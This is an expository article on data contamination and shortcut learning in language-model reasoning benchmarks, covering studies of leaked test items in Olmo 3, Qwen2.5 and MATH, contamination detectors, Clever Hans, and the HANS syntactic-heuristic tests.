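# Data contamination and shortcut learning in language-model reasoning benchmarks, and the simulated and randomised tests used against them

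## What contamination and shortcuts are, and what a simulated test is

A benchmark is a set of test items with known answers, which researchers use to score and compare language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own). Reasoning benchmarks contain items such as mathematics word problems, logic puzzles, and short stories followed by a question. A model's score is usually the percentage of items it answers correctly, and this can overstate how well the model reasons. The model may have been trained on the items or close variants of them, which researchers call contamination. Or some surface feature of the items may give the answers away, so that a simple rule, called a shortcut, does as well as reasoning would. Test designers have responded with programs that generate new items on demand, often by simulating a small world and randomising its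 contents.

### How a score supports a claim

Benchmark scores matter mainly as evidence of a broader ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, breaks the inference from score to ability into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. Its example is GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly, and the claim is whatever the researchers conclude about the phenomenon. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which the score is evidence for the claim. Only 53.4% of the articles in the review offered any evidence that their benchmark had it. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026),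 AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if score and capability were the same thing.

The inference works roughly like a poll. The test items are a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and a model that solves 60% of a fair sample should solve about 60% of the rest. The inference fails if the model handles the sampled items differently from the rest. For example, a lookup table containing every test question and its answer would score 100%, but nobody could infer from that score whether it would correctly answer a question outside the test.

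For this reason, machine-learning researchers keep the data a model learns from separate from the data used to test it. When a model learns from much of the internet, people outside the developer cannot easily confirm this separation, because they do not have the training data for most large models. *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (Ma, Sansom and colleagues, 2023) defines contamination as the lack of a verifiable split between training and test data.

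### Three grades of contamination

Contamination here means that a model's training data includes test items or material equivalent to them. The simplest case is an exact duplicate, where a training item contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting. Developers can search for matching strings and delete what they find.

A semantic duplicate of a test item is a training problem that is worded differently, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. The training problem can be more general than the test item, as long as the same algorithm solves both. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks. One task is to write a function that flattens a nested list (a list that contains other lists). An open model's training data contained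 a function that did the same thing with a different method and different variable names, leaving almost no shared text for a string search to match. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists solution fragments, discussion threads and synthetic data as other remnants that survive when exact copies are deleted.

Generator exposure is looser still. It is training on items from the same program that later produces the test, even if the model never saw a test item. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that also applies here. A model that has seen three questions in the style of GSM8K may still need to reason about the fourth, but after 10,000 it may only need to complete a familiar pattern. People wrote the GSM8K questions by hand, and a program that fills in a few dozen sentence patterns is presumably easier to get used to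 than their writing.

Whether generator exposure should count as contamination depends on the claim being made. A pupil who has practised 10,000 word problems can do word problems. Such practice is compatible with the claim that a model solves problems of this one kind, but it weakens the claim that the model reasons, because a test of reasoning is supposed to represent problems the model has not practised.

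### A simple model of inflation

Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the test items and answers those with accuracy m, while its true accuracy, on items it has not met, is a. The observed score is then

c·m + (1 − c)·a.

If a model's true accuracy (a) is 60%, and it has memorised 20% of the items (c) and answers those with 95% accuracy (m), its score is 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 67%, seven points too high. The excess equals c·(m − a), so it shrinks as true accuracy rises. With the same leak, a model whose true accuracy is 90% gains only one point. Contamination therefore inflates weak models' scores most, and it can reverse a ranking. A clean model with a true accuracy of 65% would rank below the contaminated model in this example.

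Dropping the leaked items and scoring the rest recovers a only if two assumptions hold, and both can fail. The first is that leaked items are as hard as the others. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in training data. In that case, the remaining items are harder on average than the full set, and the new score is too low. The second assumption is that a leak raises accuracy only on the leaked items. In several of their experiments, training on duplicates of some items also raised accuracy on other items of the same benchmark, but mostly not on related benchmarks, a pattern they call shallow generalization. Where this happens, a itself is inflated, and dropping items cannot recover the true accuracy. With pure generator exposure, c can be zero and the score still too high. The formula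 works fairly well for exact duplicates but is only a first approximation for other kinds of contamination.

### Cues, shortcuts and Clever Hans

A score can be misleading even when the test-taker has not memorised the answers. In the early 1900s, a horse called Hans became famous in Berlin for answering questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof. His owner, the schoolmaster Wilhelm von Osten, seems to have believed in the horse's abilities, and a commission that examined the act in 1904 found no trickery.

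In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse on the same kinds of question, sometimes with a questioner who knew the answer and sometimes with one who did not. Shown cards with numerals, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the two men repeated each sum knowing the result, he got 29 of 31. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. The horse was right in 89% of 56 trials when he could see the questioner and in 2 of 35 when he could not. Pfungst found that Hans was watching for a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without noticing when the taps reached the right number.

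The head jerk is a cue, a feature of the situation that predicts the answer. In a written test, the cue might be word order or the position of an object in a story. "Stop tapping when the head goes up" is a shortcut, a rule that uses cues to get right answers without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. Unlike a memorised answer, a shortcut works on new items, so Hans could answer sums he had never been given. New questions would have exposed memorisation, but not Hans's shortcut. To expose that, Pfungst had to change the situation so that the cue no longer predicted the answer.

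The blinders are an early case of what machine-learning researchers call an ablation, which removes part of an item to see whether the answer depends on it. If the score collapses when something irrelevant is removed, such as the view of the questioner, the answers depended on a cue. Researchers can also remove something essential, such as the story a question is about, and if the score holds up, the model cannot have needed the story. A related check is the shortcut baseline, the score of a simple rule or small classifier that uses only cues. If "always pick the longest answer" scores 70%, a model that scores 75% has done only slightly better than the shortcut.

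*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the general account of the problem, using a toy example in which a small neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures made the same way, but it was reduced to guessing when the shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned to go by location. At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well (go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since moons are smaller), and nothing in those pictures marks shape as the intended one. Telling the rules apart requires test data that differ systematically from the training data, and no number of test pictures from the same source can substitute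 for that.

On this account, shortcuts have two sources. Some cue in the data happens to correlate with the answer, and the training procedure rewards any feature that separates right answers from wrong ones, however superficial. More data does not reliably help, since large datasets have regularities of their own. Geirhos and colleagues also give an example from language, in which BERT, an early language model, did better than chance at picking the right line of argument by relying on the word "not". They borrow a rule of caution from animal psychology and propose crediting a network with a high-level ability only where shortcut learning cannot explain the result. They do not deny that networks can have such abilities.

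The networks in that account were trained on data produced in the same way as the test data. Today's language models are often tested on benchmarks they have not trained on, so they can make little use of quirks peculiar to a benchmark, because they have had no chance to learn them. Generator exposure gives them that chance, since a model that has trained on thousands of items from one program can learn whatever regularities the program has. This is why contamination and shortcuts are hard to separate in practice.

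### Generators and simulated worlds

A generator is a program that produces test items and their correct answers by random sampling. It first samples a hidden state, then computes the answer from that state, and then writes the text or draws the picture that the model receives. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current generator that tests reasoning about connection, enclosure and knots in pictures. For a maze item, the program places walls at random, computes which marked points connect to a target point, draws the maze, and writes the question by filling slots in a fixed text, called a template. Automatic checks remove ambiguous or unsolvable cases. The designers control difficulty by setting numbers such as the count of walls, the size of the grid or how often a rope crosses itself. No human has to label the items, because the program computes each answer from the hidden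 state. Generators of pure calculation problems work in the same way. *BeyondBench* (2025) also verifies that each problem has a single solution or, if it has several, lists them all.

In a simulated test, the hidden state is a small world that changes by fixed rules, with places, objects and sometimes agents who see only part of what happens. The model may read an account of events and answer questions about it, or it may act in the world step by step. MindTopo also includes tasks where the model acts, such as one in which it places a block each turn on a hexagonal board to fence in a cat before it escapes. Designers can randomise names, numbers, the layout of rooms, where things start, who does what in which order, how sentences are phrased, and which answer option is correct.

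Generating test items with a program deals well with exact duplicates if the number of possible states is large, although Ge and colleagues still had to discard five repeats from a puzzle about sliding coloured blocks. It does much less to remove cues. Any feature the designer forgot to randomise stays the same in every item, and even a randomised feature can accidentally correlate with the answer because of how the program computes it. Ge and colleagues warn that their own drawings and templates could introduce shortcuts, and they ran controls for this, including an ablation that leaves only the text of the question. Generator exposure also remains possible, because anyone with a copy of the program can produce large numbers of practice items.

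Designers who expect models to train on their simulated worlds often divide the environments or tasks into a seen set, available for training, and an unseen set, kept for testing, and compare the scores. A large drop from seen to unseen suggests that the model has memorised particular rooms or puzzles. Equal scores are harder to interpret, because they may mean either that the model has the skill or that the two sets share a cue. The star-and-moon network would have passed such a test if both sets had put the stars in the same corners. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how much the unseen set differs from the seen one.

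### The false-belief task

Many of the simulated tests concern theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or know. They derive from the false-belief task, which asks where someone will look for an object that was moved in their absence. *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) describes the best-known version, in which an experimenter acts out a scene with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne moves it to her box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where she will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket. Two control questions, about where the marble is now and where it was at the start, check that the child has followed the scene. In a second trial the marble ended up in the experimenter's pocket, and the children who failed now pointed to the pocket,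 which ruled out a preference for one position. The task was passed by 23 of the 27 typically developing preschool children and 4 of the 20 autistic children.

"Where will Sally look?" is a first-order question, about what one person believes about the world. A second-order question is about what one person believes another believes. *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) uses a story in which Murat leaves his chocolate in a drawer and his sister Ayla moves it to a toy box. Murat sees her do it through the window, but she doesn't notice him. Murat will look in the toy box, but Ayla thinks he will look in the drawer. Children start to answer first-order questions correctly at about four, and second-order questions one to three years later.

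A child who wrongly answers "toy box" to the second-order question may be reporting where the chocolate is, or where Murat will look. Arslan and colleagues used a version in which the mother later moves the chocolate to the TV stand, so that each way of thinking leads to a different answer. Tests for language models need to separate ways of thinking in the same way. In the Sally-Anne scene, the basket is both the answer to the belief question and the place where the marble started, so a model can pass by naming the first place without considering what Sally believes. The scene is also heavily exposed to contamination. Ma and colleagues point out that training data may include the psychology papers themselves, and that many studies tested models with the original wording or something close to it. They argue for placing the model in a simulated environment instead, such as a grid world, where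 agents move and handle objects on a two-dimensional grid of cells.

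## Olmo 3 and MATH: leaked test items and what they add to a score

Unlike most developers, the Allen Institute for AI published the training data for its 2025 Olmo 3 models. Spiesberger and colleagues searched that data for semantic duplicates of benchmark items, then trained models on duplicates to see how much scores would rise.

### Searching Olmo 3's training data

A string search misses most semantic duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues compared texts by meaning. They searched a 1% random sample of the text from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next word of general text, and all the smaller datasets from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. An embedding model turned every passage and every test item into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. They measured how close two lists were by cosine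 similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the lists when they are treated as arrows.

Two problems about sorting lists can sound alike and need different solutions, so high similarity doesn't prove that a training passage duplicates a test item. For each test item and each of five training datasets, the researchers picked 100 passages from the most similar 0.1% and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether each one duplicated the item. A passage counted as a duplicate if its task was the same as the test task, included it as a special case, or supplied the key idea for solving it. A stronger model rechecked the passages judged to be duplicates.

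By this count, every MBPP task and 75.9% of the Codeforces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, since they searched only a sample of the pretraining data and their judge missed some duplicates. On 190 hand-labelled pairs, it missed 30% of the Codeforces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. It also accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates, which matters because each test item has hundreds of chances to match. False matches can hardly explain the MBPP result, since about 40% of the sampled passages were judged duplicates. The Codeforces figure is less certain and depends more on the second judge.

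It is also debatable how many of these pairs should count as leaks. In 63% of the Codeforces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements and shared only an algorithm. A programmer who learns an algorithm from one problem and applies it to another would normally get credit for that. Near-verbatim restatements made up 15% of the Codeforces pairs and 2% of the MBPP pairs.

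ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic grid puzzles, is a clearer case. At least 49.5% of its test set appeared word for word in Olmo 3's data for reinforcement learning, a late training stage that rewards the model for good answers to problems. Among puzzles with a grid of 4×4 or larger, the share was at least 70%. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores of 18% after supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples), 28.4% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. The answer pairs contained no copies of the puzzles, so Spiesberger and colleagues attributed the rise from 18% to 28.4% to better reasoning and the last 4.5 points to the leak. Some of those 4.5 points could also come from better reasoning, since reinforcement learning included many problems that were not in the test. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

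The Olmo team had filtered its data against benchmarks, as other large developers do. Nearly all the filters developers have described look for shared strings, often runs of 10 to 20 consecutive words or word pieces. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several of them on the duplicate pairs they had found. The best single filter, OpenAI's 50-character string match for GPT-4, removed 6.5% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. These figures slightly understate how well the filters work, because the Olmo team's own filtering had presumably already removed the duplicates that are easiest to catch. Even so, passing such a filter is almost no evidence that a dataset is free of semantic duplicates.

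### Training on half a benchmark

To measure how duplicates affect a score, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the seen items), and tested it on the original items of both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the step-by-step solutions used in the fine-tuning. The benchmarks were MBPP, ZebraLogic and MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries that a language model wrote from logical outlines of each suspect's means, motive and opportunity. MuSR is the clearest test because the search had found nothing like it in Olmo 3's data. The semantic duplicates of MuSR items were new stories written from the same outline, or from an outline changed in ways that do not affect who the murderer is.

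Each benchmark also had a control, a related benchmark on which scores should rise if the model had become better at reasoning in general. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact duplicates | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR, most altered duplicates | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3, 29.8 |
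| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact duplicates | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
| MBPP, rewritten solutions | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by up to 22 points on mysteries the model had never seen in any form, as much as on the ones it had trained on. Training instead on the most similar passages from Olmo 3's own data, none of them duplicates, moved the score by less than three points, so a similar topic is not enough to produce the gain. On ZebraLogic, paraphrases barely helped, and puzzles that the researchers had shuffled, moved to new categories and paraphrased all at once lowered accuracy to about 28%. The ZebraLogic experiment is the hardest to interpret because many of the "unseen" puzzles had already leaked into Olmo 3's training.

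The MuSR result, with a large gain on unseen items and none on the control, is the clearest case of shallow generalization. Here the simple formula for an inflated score, c·m + (1 − c)·a, gives too low a figure. In the MuSR run with exact duplicates, half the items leaked (c = 0.5), accuracy on them was 87.9% (m), and accuracy before the leak was 66.0% (a). The formula predicts a score of 77%, and the actual score was 87.6%. The missing term is the gain g on items that did not leak, so that the excess becomes

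c·(m − a) + (1 − c)·g.

Dropping the leaked half would not help, since the model scores 87.3% on the rest. For exact duplicates of MBPP, where the leak had little effect on the unseen half, the old formula predicts a score of 54.7%, and the actual score was 55.9%.

The evidence that these gains are shallow is weaker than the evidence that they exist. The MuSR control was a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, when guessing gives about 24%, so the model could have improved a good deal at murder mysteries without its score on the control rising. The ZebraLogic control consisted of science questions, which have little to do with logic grids. The best-matched control was HumanEval, a Python benchmark like MBPP, the benchmark it was paired with, and the semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that the flat controls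 are weak evidence. When a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the solutions, accuracy on MuSR reached about 82% instead of 86% or 87%. This suggests that Olmo 3 was partly learning a method for solving mysteries of this kind, which is a skill, though perhaps a narrow one.

Training only on duplicates is also unrealistic, so the researchers tested a more typical mix. They estimated from their search that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP task, and they added MuSR duplicates to ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate. The set of 10,000 examples included four duplicates of each of 125 seen mysteries. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen mysteries than the same models trained on clean data.

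This is probably high for a typical benchmark. The rate comes from MBPP, whose tasks are everyday programming exercises, while MuSR had no natural duplicates. Since all 125 mysteries had duplicates at once, 5% of the training examples were murder mysteries. For Olmo 3, there was no difference after five passes, and the later gap was partly due to the cleanly trained model getting worse, from 57.4% to 51.0%. The two other models, from Alibaba's Qwen family, showed the effect earlier and without that complication.

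### Pretraining with a known number of copies

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, added copies of a test set during pretraining rather than during fine-tuning, when a model already has most of its abilities. They used the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. It contains 5,000 problems with full solutions, about 1.4 million tokens (the words and word pieces that models read and write). They trained separate models from scratch on web text mixed with 0, 1, 3, 10 and so on up to 3,162 copies of this test set. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which is very small by current standards.

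With up to 10 copies, the models answered about as many problems correctly as clean models did. At around 100 copies, which is about 2% of everything the largest model read, accuracy jumped to near its maximum. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies. The models' predictions changed with far fewer copies than their answers did. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured loss, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the tokens of the correct solutions. They fitted a curve to the clean models' losses to estimate the lowest loss possible with unlimited computing power. Almost every model that had seen even one copy had a loss below that estimate. The estimate extrapolates from a handful of very small models, so the comparison with unlimited computing power should not be taken too literally, but it does show that a single copy affects a model's predictions.

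None of this carried over when the researchers reworded the problems or altered their numbers. Accuracy was then between 0% and 0.04% at every model size and level of contamination. These models were very different from the one in the MuSR test, where the result looks like the opposite. Without contamination, models this small can solve practically no competition problems, so they have no skill for the leaked solutions to improve, whereas Olmo 3 could already solve two thirds of the mysteries. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in larger models contamination and real ability would interact in ways their experiment could not show.

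The study's more useful contribution may be its account of how recitation breaks down. To reproduce a memorised solution, a model has to get every token right, or nearly so. If it has a 99% chance at each token, it will complete a solution of 100 tokens 37% of the time and one of 400 tokens only 2% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the chance per token is not constant, because the further a model gets into a memorised text, the surer it becomes of the next token. For most of the models, the surprise at token t was roughly E + A·t^(−α), where E, A and α depend on the model and the number of copies. The probability of reciting a whole solution of T tokens is then

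P(T) ≈ exp(−Σ (E + A·t^(−α))), summed over the tokens.

If E is clearly above zero, this probability shrinks exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is at most 1, it still falls towards zero, but more slowly. If E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the sum stops growing, so the probability that the model recites a solution never drops below some fixed level, however long the solution is.

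This makes memorised answers sensitive to temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and heavily contaminated models reproduced long solutions almost as reliably as short ones. Raising the temperature to 1 cut the accuracy of lightly contaminated models by about half, and that of the most contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. The drop was larger for longer solutions. The largest model trained on 316 copies lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it at 400 tokens. A sharp drop in score when the temperature goes up is therefore a warning sign of contamination, at least for small models.

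Further training can also hide or reveal a leak. Training on more fresh text weakened the effect of the copies. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems, which is legitimate, lowered the test-set loss for models trained on fewer than 10 copies. It raised the loss for models trained on more, apparently because those models forgot solutions they had memorised.

### Qwen and the truncated problems

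In 2025, several groups reported that reinforcement learning improved the MATH scores of Qwen2.5 models, released the year before, even with very little feedback and in some cases with random rewards. The same training did little for Llama 3.1, a model of similar size from Meta. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5 had been trained on the test problems.

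In one test, models received the beginning of each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from the MATH test set, and continued it. One problem is to count the positive integers n > 1 for which 2^24 is a perfect nth power. Given only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote out the rest of the question and solved it correctly, while Llama continued with an unrelated question about divisors. Given the first 60% of each problem, the specialised model Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remainder exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. Llama's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems from May 2025, which appeared too late to be in Qwen2.5's training data, the Qwen model's figures dropped to 0% and 2%. These problems are a good control because a model that was merely good at guessing how problems continue should have had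 some success with them too.

To test random rewards on problems that had not leaked, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on these when rewards were accurate. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. Random rewards had markedly raised accuracy on MATH-500, but the usual chat format had lowered the model's score before this training, and much of the apparent gain was a return to its score without that format rather than learning.

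They also propose a reason why random rewards could bring out memorised answers. In each update, a token's probability can move only about 20% from its old value before the training algorithm stops the movement or pushes back. For a token with a probability of 0.50, the limits are 0.40 and 0.60, and random pushes up and down roughly cancel. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit takes effect, so random rewards tend to make already likely tokens likelier, and most tokens in a memorised solution are already likely.

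The completion test is strong evidence of contamination, but it is less certain that contamination, rather than mathematical strength, explains the gains from random rewards. Long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more ways than being new, and Wu and colleagues had to use a graded reward for it because models almost never got the exact decimal right. They reject a competing explanation, that random rewards encourage a useful habit Qwen already had, such as reasoning in code. Newly written competition problems would have separated the two explanations better. A result about training methods that holds only for Qwen2.5 on MATH-500 has little value, and their advice to test several model families on uncontaminated problems seems right. Qwen2.5 was also fairly good at mathematics, and with accurate rewards it improved more than Llama on the new arithmetic problems.

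### Detecting contamination from outside

The completion test depends on word-for-word memory. Many other detectors only check whether a model assigns unusually high probability to a text. This works for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning because they directly raise the probability of the training text. Reinforcement learning does not directly raise it, since the model writes its own solutions and the reward depends on the result. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested detectors by adding items from four benchmarks to reinforcement-learning data and keeping other items of the same kinds out of it. They scored each detector by how often it ranks a random leaked item above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.50. The standard measure of a text's probability averaged 0.51 on one model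 and 0.53 on another.

Their own method has the model solve a problem, then shows it that solution and asks for a different one. They measure the model's uncertainty at every token and compare the pattern across the two solutions. If the patterns are very similar, the model is probably still following a solution path that was rewarded in training. The method scored 0.70 and 0.64, which is better than guessing but far too unreliable to identify individual leaked items. Two of the four benchmarks were yearly editions of the AIME mathematics competition with only 30 problems each, so their separate results are rough.

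Reinforcement learning can also hide an earlier leak. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on worked solutions to half the items of six benchmarks. Several detectors could identify the contamination at first, and the best scored 0.89, helped by information about what the training data are like. After a short period of reinforcement learning on clean problems, the model gave seen and unseen items more similar probabilities, and detection became harder as training continued. The contaminated model's scores were still inflated, averaging 45.6% against 40.5% for a model that had been through both stages with clean data. Wang and colleagues trace the concealment to the same limit on updates that Wu and colleagues used to explain the gains from random rewards. They also found that leaking test questions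 into the reinforcement-learning stage alone made no significant difference to scores over short training, which is consistent with the modest rise on ZebraLogic.

They found a different problem with models that are already strong at reasoning. Fine-tuning them on benchmark questions with full solutions inflated scores a lot, yet most detectors did no better than chance. This was because the models also became more confident on similar questions they had not seen, which resembles what happened on MuSR. A detector that relies on a gap between seen and unseen items fails when the gain has spread to both.

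Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, try to get around this by preventing the model from reasoning. Their method, the Zero-CoT Probe, blocks the chain of thought, the series of intermediate steps that current models usually write out before they answer. With open models, the researchers begin the response themselves with words announcing the final answer, so the model can only fill it in. With closed models, they instruct the model to give only the answer. They then compare accuracy on the original problems with accuracy on versions that have new wording and new numbers of similar size. For instance, a problem about 6 books in a 12-inch stack, at 80 pages to the inch, becomes one about 5 notebooks in a 15-inch stack, at 90 pages to the inch. A model that can do such sums in one step should do equally well on both versions, but one that has learned to go straight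 from the original question to "160" should do worse on the new one.

The method works well on known cases. Qwen2.5-Math was openly trained on the MATH training problems. Without reasoning, it solved 49% of those problems, 43% of paraphrases with the same numbers, and 31% of versions with new numbers. The method can therefore detect memorisation that survives rewording, where string-based tests fail. On GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems too recent for Qwen2.5-Math to have seen, the model solved 23% of the originals and 22% of the altered versions.

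With the chain of thought left in, the difference disappeared. Qwen2.5-Math scored 95.8% on the original GSM8K training problems and 96.2% on the altered versions. Lan and colleagues describe this as reasoning masking memorisation, and reasoning does hide memorisation from the probe. The result also means that memorisation added nothing measurable to the model's ordinary score on these problems. A positive result from the probe shows that a model remembers answers, but the size of the gap is a poor guide to how inflated its published score is.

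Lan and colleagues summarise each result as a "contamination confidence" between 0.5 (no evidence) and 1. This is an upper bound on the probability that a model is contaminated, not an estimate of it, and assumes even odds beforehand. A result that is just statistically significant (p = 0.05) gives only 0.71. On the MATH-500 test problems, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 38.0% on the originals and 32.9% on the altered versions, for a confidence of 0.98. The later GPT-5.1 showed little difference, with a confidence of 0.55, though Lan and colleagues decline to conclude that its training data were clean. For Qwen3, accuracy alone gave only 0.72 on MATH-500, while the probabilities the model assigned to the correct answers gave more than 0.99. Those probabilities are available for open models but often not for closed ones.

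The method needs problems whose numbers can change without changing the difficulty, and it relies on closed models following an instruction not to reason. It still detects contamination after training on a few altered versions of each problem. When Lan and colleagues trained a model on three paraphrases and three renumbered versions, it scored 39% on the originals and 29% on fresh numbers. A model trained on enough variants to score equally well on both would pass as clean. Lan and colleagues count such equal scores as real ability, but they could also come from exposure to the generator, which the method cannot detect.

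## Sentence structure and answer position as cues: HANS and multiple-choice tests

Benchmark answers can be easy to predict from surface features even when no items have leaked. Researchers first studied this closely in natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

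### Classifiers that read half the item

People hired online wrote the hypotheses for several large inference datasets, and they developed habits. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues give an example in which the premise is that a woman selling bamboo sticks is talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that there are at least three people on the dock, the neutral one is that she is selling the sticks to provide for her family, and the contradiction is that she is not taking money. Writers often produced an entailed sentence by removing details such as gender or number, and a neutral one by adding a purpose. The word "not" suggested a contradiction.

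Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it did far better than chance. Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), arguing that inference should depend on both sentences. A partial-input baseline is a classifier that sees only part of each item, and it combines an ablation with a shortcut baseline.

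New datasets still have such cues. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which tests knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures, includes a rule that predicts the label only from how many words the two sentences share. On the unfiltered items, the rule had an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed and false labels) of 57%, compared with about 33% for guessing among three equally common labels. Filtering lowered the rule's score to 54% on the normal set and 40% on a hard set.

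### HANS and its three heuristics

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models also used cues in the structure of the sentences. They described three shortcuts, which they called syntactic heuristics:

- The lexical overlap heuristic assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words.
- The subsequence heuristic assumes that it entails any unbroken run of its words.
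- The constituent heuristic assumes that it entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, such as a clause.

All three heuristics usually work on MNLI, a standard inference dataset. Its training set had 2,158 examples that supported the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, so a model could have treated them as an exception and still relied on the heuristic.

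McCoy and colleagues therefore wrote a generator, HANS, that produces items on which the heuristics fail. For each heuristic, it has five templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 items per template. They chose the vocabulary so that any of the people mentioned could plausibly do any of the things described, so plausibility is no clue to the answer. They trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, which was then among the best. The table gives the models' accuracy, in per cent, on items where the heuristic fails. Guessing would give 50%.

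| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | BERT | Other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 16 | 1–2 |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 4 | 2–6 |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 16 | 1–11 |

BERT scored 84% on MNLI's test set and at least 95% on items where the heuristics work. People also find the sentences somewhat tricky, with online participants getting 76% right and linguists 97%. But the online participants did equally well whether or not the hypothesis followed from the premise, whereas nearly all the models' errors were ones the heuristics predict.

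McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new items from the HANS templates to the training data, and BERT's accuracy rose to 100% for all three heuristics. This is generator exposure, since the training and test items came from the same templates, so the result is little evidence of whether BERT had learned to reason about sentence structure. A further experiment suggests that it had partly learned new shortcuts. When the added data included passive premises only in items where the hypothesis did not follow, BERT's accuracy on passives where it did follow fell from 100% to 0%. The extra training also transferred to some extent to another group's sentences comparing two things, raising accuracy on the non-entailed items from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

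In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT trained in the ordinary way still scored about 10% on this test's lexical overlap items where the heuristic gives the wrong answer. A method that searches for shortcuts and trains the model to rely on them less raised this to 54%, with large differences between runs.

### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

HANS tested models trained for a single task. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether general-purpose language models learn a related shortcut, associating a subject area with a syntactic template, which is a sequence of parts of speech. In their opening example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which share a template.

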